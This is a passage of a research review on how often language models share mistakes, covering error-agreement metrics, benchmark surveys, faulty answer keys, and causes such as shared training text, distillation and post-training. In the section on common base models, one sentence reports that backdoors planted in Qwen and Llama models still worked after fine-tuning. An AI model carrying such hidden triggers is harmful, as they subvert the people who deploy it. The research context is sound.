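When w = 1 and only 2 of 16 other models miss a question, a joint failure by the two models being compared adds 0.875 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.87 to the sum if each had a 10% chance of failing. If 14 of the 16 miss the question and each of the two had a 90% chance of failing, a joint failure adds only 0.125 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.02. The first failure counts for more because two models that both miss a question almost every other model answers correctly are more likely to share a weakness.

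Kuai and colleagues test whether a BEI is larger than chance would produce by simulating many sets of answers in which the two models fail independently at the fitted rates. They also correct for testing all 153 pairs of their 18 models. However, BEI values are hard to compare between pairs because they can't exceed the share of questions that both models miss, so accurate pairs score low almost automatically. The ten highest values all belong to pairs of older Llama and Qwen models.

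### Tempting distractors

Some wrong options are more attractive than others. If most models that miss a question about Louis XIII's mother choose Catherine de' Medici, two models both choosing her is weak evidence of a special connection between them. The baseline of one match in three is too low in such cases because it assumes that each of the three wrong options is equally likely to be chosen.

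Kuai and colleagues address this with Cumulative Information Gain, or CIG. For each distractor they estimate the probability π that a model which errs will choose it, using the wrong answers of the remaining models plus one imaginary vote for each distractor. Two independent models that both err then match with probability m = Σπ², and

CIG = (1/T) × sum over joint errors of (−log m) × (Z − m)

where T is the total number of questions and Z is 1 if the two models chose the same distractor and 0 otherwise. The factor −log m gives more weight to matches that would be unlikely by chance.

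Suppose 12 other models miss a four-option question. If their answers split 4–4–4 among the distractors, m is 0.33 and a match between the two models adds 0.73 to the sum. If they split 10–1–1, m is 0.57 and a match adds only 0.24. If no other model misses the question, only the imaginary votes remain, so the baseline is an even split. CIG is therefore least able to allow for a tempting distractor on the easy questions where a match looks most suspicious.

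CIG and BEI give different results. The pairs with the highest CIG include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which come from rival developers. Kuai and colleagues also found that AI judges wrongly approved a model's answers more often when the judge and the model had a high BEI or CIG.

### Who decides what is hard

Researchers can't observe a question's difficulty directly, so they infer it from how many models miss the question. The estimate therefore depends on which models they include. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter.

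Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. They applied item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty together. In the theory's basic form, the chance that model j answers item i correctly is Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, and a_i is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the baseline can also account for the appeal of particular wrong options. They then measured how correlated the models' remaining errors were.

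Once Jo and colleagues let question difficulty vary, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. The models may share little beyond finding the same questions hard, but a second experiment suggests that the difficulty estimates can hide shared weaknesses. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost independent of one another. Correlations among them emerged as the researchers added other developers' models. If difficulty is estimated only from OpenAI models, a weakness they all share is counted as question difficulty.

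Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as independent behaviour, so better fit is no reason to prefer a baseline. An analyst has to decide which similarities to expect and which to count as dependence. Jo and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable baselines and explaining any differences. In the Hugging Face data, they found two clusters of models that corresponded more closely to developer and model family than to skill in particular subjects, and concluded that some real dependence exists. They could not tell whether the same was true of the HELM data.

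Adjusting for difficulty can remove the shared errors that an ensemble's owner cares about. When w is above 0, BEI gives no weight to a question that all the other models miss. In the common-shock example, every pair would therefore have a BEI of about zero, although no vote could correctly answer the 5% of questions that every model gets wrong. A difficulty-adjusted measure can identify two models that are unusually alike compared with the rest of the pool, but the all-wrong rate β is needed to measure how often the whole pool is wrong.

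### Answer format

Multiple-choice tests limit the wrong answers a model can give, so two models' errors are more likely to match by chance. On tests where models write their own answers, independent errors almost never match, so Goel and colleagues recommend a chance agreement of just a₁a₂.

The answer options alone can also influence which one a model chooses. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without the passages they referred to, 1,200 times each. On three of them it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he removed the questions too and left only the options, it still strongly favoured some over others. Two models with similar preferences would give matching answers on a test without sharing any mistaken belief about its subject.

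Yet the same multiple-choice format can hide questions that no model knows how to answer. If 20 models guess independently on a four-option question, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.3%. Chen asked the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without options. With options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without them, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and 10 questions got no correct answers. The questions were otherwise worded the same, so their subject matter can't explain the difference. But a panel of five AI judges graded the free answers, and any errors the judges shared would affect the count of questions that every model missed.

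Grading software can also introduce errors. Chen's first grading program looked for the first answer letter in a model's reply and often misread long replies. Correcting this changed Llama-4-Maverick's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points. If a grader misreads two wordy models on the same questions, it records shared mistakes that never happened, so researchers need to read a sample of them to check.

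### Wrong answer keys

Models may also appear to share a mistake when they give the correct answer to a question whose answer key is wrong, as Bradley's 2024 study illustrates. He analysed the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions with up to ten options each. Even the least similar pair of models chose the same wrong options significantly more often than they would have by picking at random.

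All 37 models were marked wrong on the same 160 questions. If they had chosen at random among nine wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of the models. Its actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, spread roughly evenly. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and for six of those questions the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers these cases exceptional and writes that the key is correct for most questions. His models are now old, but errors in an answer key can make newer models appear to share mistakes too.

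Errors in a test's answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 4% of the questions in a four-option test, and two models make independent errors spread evenly over the incorrect options. If each model's true error rate is 20%, they will give the same answer on 53% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each model's true error rate is 5%, they will give the same answer on 90% of those questions. The models would seem to share more of their mistakes as they became more capable, even though both were right in most of the cases where they matched. Before claiming such a trend, researchers should have experts recheck the questions that many good models miss in the same way.

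### What excess agreement does not reveal

Excess agreement that survives these checks shows that two models' errors depend on something they have in common, but not what that is. Geirhos and colleagues note that making similar errors is necessary but not sufficient for two systems to be using the same strategy. For example, two sorting programs can produce identical output through different steps. Kuai and colleagues likewise say that their audit finds associations but does not establish where they come from.

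Two models might give the same wrong answer because both trained on text that contained it, or because one trained on the other's output. They might also reach it separately because the mistake is easy to make, as when four of Knight and Leveson's programmers compared cosines instead of angles. Training the models on entirely separate data would remove the first two causes but not the third.

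## Surveys of many models: how often they share mistakes, and whether capability increases it

Most claims that better models share more mistakes go back to two surveys from 2025. The larger one, by Kim and colleagues, covers 349 models that answered 12,032 questions for the Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models that answered 14,042 questions for HELM. Hugging Face listed about 2,000 models, many of which were modified versions of the same few. Kim and colleagues began with the 500 most accurate, kept all those from major developers that had usable data, and took at most five from any individual who had modified someone else's model. They also had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

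When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance, so a few near-identical models can't account for these high averages.

Some pairs made nearly identical errors, though. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both missed about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer to all but about four. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two. Separately trained models would be unlikely to agree that closely, so a list of models from different companies may contain fewer distinct models than it seems.

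For the résumés, a model's error is its rating minus the human rating. For an average pair of models from different companies, these errors had a correlation of 0.65. This correlation is hard to interpret because any quirk in the human ratings affects every model's error in the same way.

### What predicts a match

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts how often two models match from facts about them. It expresses accuracy in standard deviations from the average model. For HELM, the formula starts at 0.602, adds 0.022 if the models come from the same company, adds about 0.055 for each standard deviation by which either model exceeds average accuracy, and adds 0.026 times the product of the two models' deviations. The coefficients imply these values:

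| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different companies, both one standard deviation below average | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Different companies, both average | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Different companies, both one standard deviation above average | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Same company, both average | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The first two columns show how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and the third shows the correlation between their rating errors. For the résumés, "accuracy" means how well a model's ratings correlate with the human ones, and the effect of two models coming from the same company is not statistically significant.

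On HELM, accuracy matters much more than company for how often two models make the same mistakes. On Hugging Face, two average models from the same company match more often than two strong models from different companies, and sharing a base architecture, such as Llama, adds another 8 percentage points. Weak pairs on Hugging Face match about as often as average pairs, so the rate rises with accuracy only in the upper half of the accuracy range.

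The formula explains 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face, 42% on the résumés and 61% on HELM. Its standard errors are tiny, but they probably understate the uncertainty, because they appear to be calculated as if the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs were independent, although each model belongs to 348 of them.

Another regression, in the appendix, is more useful to someone who wants one model to check another. Among questions that at least one of two models missed, it predicts how often both gave the same wrong answer, an error that comparing their answers would not reveal. On HELM, this share rises from 23% for two models one standard deviation below average to 32% for two models one standard deviation above. On Hugging Face, it is 26% for both pairs. Independent errors would coincide less often as models improved, so even the flat result means that strong models' errors overlap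 further beyond chance than weak models' errors do. But on Hugging Face, comparing answers would still reveal about the same share of mistakes for two strong models as for two weak ones.

Kim and colleagues conclude that models are converging in their errors as performance improves, which suggests a change over time, but their survey compares strong and weak models at a single point in time. The Hugging Face regression does include each model's generation. Being one standard deviation newer adds only 0.3 percentage points to the matching rate when accuracy, size and the other factors stay the same. Newer models could still share more errors because they are usually more accurate.

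### Comparing only across developers

The second survey, by Goel and colleagues, used 130 models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Its two tests were MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face questions also came from MMLU-Pro, so the two surveys are not fully independent.

Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five bands by accuracy. They then calculated each model's average CAPA, a measure of agreement beyond what accuracy implies, with other developers' models in the same band. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests, and within individual subjects and tasks. Because the comparison excluded models from the same developer, the trend can't come from developers building one of their own models on another, though a developer may still have trained its model on a competitor's output.

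Growing confidence could explain part of this rise, because CAPA uses the models' probabilities. If two models already favour the same options and become more confident, their CAPA rises even though their top answers stay the same. Confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other similarity measures, though they say CAPA shows the trends most clearly.

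In the first of three further checks, they grouped questions by the share of models that answered correctly. Average CAPA was similar at every level of difficulty, though slightly higher on the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend.

Second, Goel and colleagues separated base models, which are trained only to continue text, from instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. CAPA rose more steeply with accuracy among the instruction-tuned models. The researchers suggest this may be because developers used similar instruction data, although greater model confidence would have the same effect.

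The third check concerned architecture. Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer, but the developer of the Falcon3 models also released one that uses an alternative called Mamba. Goel and colleagues compared both Falcon3 models with transformers of similar accuracy from other developers:

| Pair | CAPA, base models | CAPA, instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
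| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama or Mistral transformer | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama or Mistral transformer | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |

They infer that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The base models support this, since the two Falcon3 models are the most alike even though one is a transformer and the other is a Mamba model. The instruction-tuned models don't support it, because the Falcon3 transformer is more like other developers' transformers than like the Falcon3 Mamba model. The comparison includes only one Mamba model of each type, which is too few to show whether the inference is correct.

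### Forecasts, rough estimates and Colombian law

Both surveys mainly use multiple-choice exams. Three 2026 studies cover other kinds of question or newer models, and each reports a striking figure that needs some interpretation.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A forecast's error is its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it rose to 0.78 when Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

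The correlation alone can't support this conclusion, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen and two people forecast by picking random numbers between 0 and 1. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast has a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75, almost as high as the 0.77 between GPT-4o and Gemini. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but takes those from earlier research rather than from these questions.

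Another of Spiro's results is better evidence of shared errors. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would leave an overestimate of about 11 points. Each model was also much less accurate than the combined forecast of Metaculus users.

Fortuna and Bertalanič avoid the problem of the shared outcome. They asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of 529 quantities and collected about 350 answers from each model to each question, so that random error nearly averaged out. They measured errors in powers of ten, with a sign to show whether the estimate was too high or too low. The average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.83. A few extreme quantities inflate this figure, and methods that limit their influence give 0.64 to 0.67.

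The models tended to miss in the same direction, which difficulty alone does not easily explain. A hard question can make every model's estimate worse, but if the models erred independently, some estimates would be too high and others too low. One reason they missed in the same direction is that every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at about two million. Removing this tendency still left correlations of 0.60 to 0.69, so the models also shared errors about particular quantities.

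Wrong reference answers would also push every model's measured error in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong reference answers, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. They could not tell whether the remaining shared error came from similar training text or from the way the questions were written. The models have between 3 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and most have fewer than 15 billion, so the study provides little evidence about frontier models.

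*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including newer and stronger ones such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option questions. When models answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer the questions, but that no unsupervised method of combining them can recover it.

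These numbers support a weaker conclusion. Manrique and colleagues don't report what the 87% would be by chance, and that rate could be high. If the figure is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular distractor, two failing models that picked at random would average 67%. The 98.4% isn't evidence of knowledge, because at least one of 15 people guessing at random on a four-option question would be right 98.7% of the time.

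The average model was right on about 75% of questions, and the majority vote beat it by almost 10 percentage points. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors lowered its accuracy by about 14 points. The vote did worse than Gemini partly because it weighted all models equally, including the weakest, which were right less than 60% of the time. Manrique and colleagues tested only this equal vote, so another way of combining the answers might do better.

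### Different developers are no guarantee

Evidence is mixed on whether models from different developers give more independent opinions, though people often choose them for that reason. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company or a base architecture modestly increases agreement on average. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish same-family pairs from other pairs. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

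Manrique and colleagues also grouped their models by how often they gave the same answers. Claude Opus 4.5 was grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with its relative Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the four strongest models formed a tight group. But the grouping is weak evidence that capable models share mistakes, because it was based on raw agreement, which also rises when models get more answers right.

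### What strong models have left to miss

The capability trend has another possible explanation. Strong models answer ordinary questions correctly, so the questions they still miss are disproportionately ones that are hard, have a tempting wrong answer, or are marked against a faulty answer key. Anyone who errs on such questions is likely to give the same answer. Agreement among errors could therefore rise with accuracy even if the models were not becoming more alike in any other way.

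Suppose a four-option test has 90% ordinary questions, on which errors spread evenly over the three distractors, and 10% trick questions, on which one distractor attracts 90% of the errors. On any given question, the models err independently:

| | Weak models | Strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on ordinary questions | 40% | 5% |
| Error rate on trick questions | 60% | 40% |
| Same wrong option when two models are both wrong | 43% | 76% |
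| Two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of all questions | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| Overall error rate of one model | 42% | 8.5% |
| Error rate of a majority of nine | 31% | 2.7% |

Kim and colleagues' measure would rise from 43% to 76%, a larger increase than they found between weak and strong models on HELM. Despite this higher agreement, ensembles become more useful in this example, because voting removes about two-thirds of the strong models' errors but only about a quarter of the weak models'. The strong models still answer most trick questions correctly, so a vote can usually correct the models that get one wrong.

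*ADAGE* (2026) tested 14 models on analogy questions with three kinds of wrong options, or distractors. In Arabic, models chose the distractors most similar to the right answer in 34% of their errors and unrelated ones in 27%, and this gap was wider for more capable models. When several models got a question wrong, they tended to choose the same distractor. In Amharic, where the models did little better than guessing, errors were spread almost evenly. A model may need to understand a question fairly well before a tempting distractor can mislead it, so improvement can make errors more alike.

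Wrong answer keys affect hard tests too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for testing frontier models. Of the 99 questions it reviewed closely, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) cites research showing that MMLU, an older test and the source of the HELM questions, contains enough errors to change model rankings.

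The hardest questions on Colombian law also fit the rival explanation. All 15 models missed five of them. Manrique and colleagues attribute two of these failures to the correct answer being a "both" or "none" option, which models tend to avoid. Of the other three questions, one asked about a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. A sixth question, which only one model got right, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

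The controls in the two surveys rule out some explanations but not this one. Kim and colleagues control for company and, in the Hugging Face data, for architecture and size, so the trend is not simply due to accurate models coming from the same companies. But their regression includes no variables for the questions themselves, and they acknowledge that stronger models might prefer wrong answers that are closer to being right.

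Goel and colleagues' check on difficulty addresses the objection more directly, but it measures a question's difficulty only by how many models answered it correctly. Two questions that half of the models miss count as equally difficult even if one has a single tempting wrong answer and the other has three equally tempting ones. The check also averages over accuracy bands, so it doesn't show whether strong models agree more than weak ones on questions of the same type.

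Jo and colleagues used a baseline that accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. This baseline removed most of the excess agreement, though it may also hide weaknesses that the models share. The study did not examine whether the remaining excess agreement rises with model accuracy.

Ambiguous questions and faulty answer keys can't explain all shared failures. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six frontier models 85 visual problems, such as counting the regions in a picture. People solved 96% of them, so many of the models' failures must have another cause. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine, and Claude Fable 5 solved three. Even if no two models had solved the same problem, all six would have failed at least 37 of the 85. When every model fails about 90% of the time, most failures are shared even if the successes overlap only weakly, as the study notes they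 did. The models may still have given different wrong answers, in which case comparing their answers would have revealed the problem.

*LLMs as a Jury* counted how often four models all gave the same wrong answer to text questions. This happened on six of 198 graduate-level science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. After inspecting the six, the paper judged four to be genuine shared errors that came from a common convention or shortcut. In one of these four, every model named the right molecule but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

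### Current models and successive generations

Most of the models in the 2025 surveys date from 2024 or earlier, and in both surveys they chose an option without first writing out any reasoning. Current models usually reason at length before answering, which could correct some shared mistakes and introduce others. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that turning on reasoning made a single model's wrong answers more similar to each other in all ten comparisons, but did not test whether they also became more similar to another model's wrong answers.

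The closest replication on recent models is *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which had language models judge which of two answers was better. On the RewardBench test, six frontier models were right about 89% of the time. Errors by frontier models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as errors by two Gemini models (0.40). The error correlation between a frontier model and a smaller open-weight one was only 0.07.

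Adjusting for question difficulty, measured by how often the open-weight models failed, hardly changed the correlation among frontier models. This counts against the idea that frontier models merely miss questions that are hard for all models. The correlation could still come from questions that only strong models tend to get wrong, or from mislabeled questions that only strong models answer correctly, so that their answers are marked wrong.

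In a second test, PKU-SafeRLHF, the models made judgements about safety. The frontier models were right only about 68% of the time and had lost most of their advantage over the open-weight models, yet their errors still had a correlation of about 0.41. They made many errors, so a shortage of ordinary errors can't explain the correlation. But safety labels record people's opinions, so the frontier models may share a different opinion rather than a mistake. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* says that its experiment does not identify the cause.

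*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculation problems that were not multiple choice. The correlation between two models' correctness ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, depending on the pair, so their failures overlapped substantially but far from completely. Part of this overlap is presumably because some calculations are harder than others.

The convergence hypothesis is about change over time, but the studies that follow successive generations of models measure how similar their answers are, not whether they share mistakes. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one example from each of 96 categories, such as a colour or a language. Across 58 models from six providers, later releases tended to give answers that were more common among models, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and answer rarity. Among models in the same size class, the correlation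 was only −0.12, which chance could easily produce. Most of the apparent change over time may therefore reflect when companies released models of different sizes.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) finds more agreement between newer models but calls the trend suggestive, because the effect of age is hard to separate from the effects of scale and of whether a model's weights are public. Agreement did not rise across successive models from one company over a few months.

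*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend, with answers from different models becoming less alike over time. The study compared models from five families, released from 2024 to 2026. Each model answered 279 open-ended questions 30 times each, and the study measured 25 features of the texts, including wording, structure and meaning. Answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 features that changed significantly, while repeated answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of 22.

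Qiu and colleagues found that the overall meaning of models' responses did converge, as did an earlier study they cite, while wording, detail and layout stayed distinct or moved apart. Two models could therefore make the same mistake in increasingly different words, and a reader who judged their independence by style would overestimate it. But the prompts had no single correct answer, so the study can't show whether mistakes are converging.

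The evidence that capable models share errors is stronger than the evidence that capability causes the sharing. Frontier models from competing companies miss many of the same questions, and in the 2025 surveys, more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. But trick questions and faulty answer keys could produce much of that trend, and neither survey tracked the same developers' models over time. To separate these explanations, researchers could give successive generations of models the same new questions, have experts check the answers, and measure the share of questions that every model in a generation misses. If that share fell as fast as the average error rate, models would not be losing their value as checks on one another as they improve.

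## Where shared mistakes come from

Someone choosing a second model to check the first needs to know why models share mistakes. A model from another company may not help much if the mistakes come from text that every developer trains on, but replacing either model might help if one learned from the other's output.

Most of the research measures how alike models are, and very little traces a particular mistake to its origin. Something that makes two models write or act alike doesn't necessarily make them wrong about the same things.

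### Common training text

A language model learns by predicting text, so a false claim that appears often in its training text becomes a likely answer. Models trained on the same pages may all fail to learn a fact that rarely appears there. The bias towards famous names probably arises this way.

Developers draw on the same sources. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced the published ancestry of 15 model families and found Wikipedia, the web archive Common Crawl and the code site GitHub among the common ancestors. These sources also go into ready-made datasets, which go into further datasets, so one page may reach a model by several routes.

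Even test questions get into the training text. The developers of three of the model families trained them on question-and-answer pairs from TheoremQA, a test of university-level mathematics and science, and also used TheoremQA to evaluate them. If the answer key is wrong on a question, all three could learn the same wrong answer, and the test would count their shared mistake as correct.

None of this shows how many shared mistakes come from shared text. Kuai and colleagues found models from rival developers choosing the same wrong options, but many of those models came from the same period, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, or GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models from the same period probably learned from similar snapshots of the web, but their developers also used similar methods and reached similar levels of ability. The analysis can't separate these explanations. A direct test would train two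 groups of models that differ only in their training text and compare their mistakes.

### Common base models

Many developers adapt an existing model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The adapted model keeps most of what the original learned, including its mistakes. If two companies both adapt Llama, their products are therefore likely to make some of the same mistakes.

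The survey by Kim and colleagues fits this, since models with the same base architecture gave the same answer more often when both were wrong. Better evidence comes from experiments that plant a fault and look for it later. Hong and colleagues cite one in which backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) planted in Qwen and Llama models still worked after fine-tuning. But attackers design backdoors to last, so ordinary factual mistakes may be easier to train away.

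### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's habits along with its skills. The best controlled evidence concerns AI agents that handle customer service tasks by calling software tools, for instance to look up a booking or cancel a flight.

In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare models using Action Graph Similarity, a measure designed to ignore similarities that the task forces on every agent. Any agent that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool, but it can choose whether to look up the booking first. The measure averages three scores. The first is how often two models agree on using or skipping such optional tools. The second compares habits such as checking a record after changing it, and the third compares how the models reuse one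 tool's output in later steps.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model, on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carrying out such tasks. They used DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training, as a control. For comparison, they also applied an older measure based on graph edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one diagram of tool calls into another.

| Similarity of the Qwen model to | Measure | Before | After |
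|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (teacher) | Action Graph Similarity | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek R1 (control) | Action Graph Similarity | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (teacher) | Graph edit similarity | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 (control) | Graph edit similarity | 0.39 | 0.59 |

By the first measure, the student moved towards its teacher and away from the control. By the second, older measure, it moved towards both, probably because it had become better at the tasks and competent agents take many of the same steps. Anyone who had used only the older measure, and compared the student only with its teacher, would have attributed to distillation a change that was mostly general improvement. The experiment has one student, one teacher and one control, and it measures habits, so it doesn't show that the student also acquired Claude's mistakes.

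Yang and colleagues also compared 18 released models with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 82.7% in its reasoning mode, almost the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 (83.0%) and well above GPT-5 (76.1%). Like Claude, it marks progress with "Excellent!" and "Perfect!". Yang and colleagues suspect that it inherited these patterns.

But Kimi-K2's similarity to Claude is less clear on failed tasks, which matter most to an ensemble. On tasks that both models in a pair completed, Kimi-K2 and Claude had an optional-tool score of 0.66, compared with 0.20 for GPT-5 and Claude. On tasks that both failed, Kimi-K2 scored 0.36 with Claude and 0.39 with GPT-5. The other two scores still put Kimi-K2 closest to Claude on failed tasks.

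In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). In November, Reuters cited a US official who said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026).

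A model can also learn from another by accident, because the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text. Hong and colleagues found an example in Anthropic's report on Claude 4. An early version of Claude 4 repeated hallucinations (made-up false statements) from Claude 3. Anthropic traced them to text written by Claude 3, which it had unintentionally collected from the web and used for training. Both models came from one company, but any other company that collected the same pages could have trained on the same false statements.

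### Similar post-training

After a model has learned to predict text, developers use post-training to teach it to follow requests and favour good answers over bad ones. A program called a reward model often scores the answers in place of human raters. If several developers use similar examples or similar reward models, they may push their models towards the same default answers. Goel and colleagues suggested that similar instruction data may explain the steeper rise in similarity among instruction-tuned models.

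Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests and compared the average ratings with the scores of six reward models. The scores matched the human ratings less closely among answers that people considered about equally good. Training on such scores could teach a model to give one of several good answers and neglect the others. However, the correlation would fall somewhat in any case, because human ratings that barely differ leave little variation for the scores to match.

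The study is better known for its main experiment, which measured how similar models' answers are when there is no right answer. Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 for testing. More than 70 models answered each request 50 times, and the paper gives detailed results for 25. To compare two answers, the researchers turned each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated a similarity score, which is close to 1 when the meanings are nearly identical.

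Jiang and colleagues warn that an ensemble may have little real diversity if its members had overlapping training. They found that answers by the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For answers by different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked to describe phone cases, for example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". The researchers don't identify the cause of the similarity, but suggest shared data or AI-written training text.

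These scores are less striking against a suitable baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but they don't share a topic. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used the original models' answers to measure the similarity of different ideas for the same request, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. So models repeat ideas more than the request requires, but by much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

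Some of the repetition is visible without embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original metaphors about time, and 90% of them mentioned a river. Post-training may not be the cause, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. A human baseline would help, but when they tried to collect one online, they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

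It is also fairly easy to get models to give the default answer less often. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, though.

### Do models that write alike fail alike?

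*Artificial Hivemind* leaves open whether models that give similar answers also fail on the same questions, because a shared answer such as a river metaphor is not a mistake. Tieman and Markou (2026) investigated this with 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They had each model answer the same 100 open-ended requests 50 times, which gave 190,000 answers, and then looked for shared failures on ten separate tests.

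They measured how differently two models write with a compression program, which shortens text by using earlier characters to predict later ones. If one answer helps the program predict another, the two take up less space together than separately. Let C(x) and C(y) be the compressed sizes of the two answers, and C(xy) the compressed size of both joined together. Then

compression distance = [C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

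If each answer compresses to 1,000 bytes and both together compress to 1,600, the distance is 0.6. It would be close to 0 for identical answers and close to 1 for answers with nothing in common.

The distance also depends on which characters the answers contain, regardless of order. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou randomly shuffled the characters in every answer 20 times, which changes only their order. They calculated the same distance for the shuffled answers and, for each request, fitted a line across all 703 pairs of models to predict the real distance from the shuffled one. They then measured how far each pair lies above or below the line and averaged this over the requests. A high value means that the two models arrange their text more differently than expected from the characters alone.

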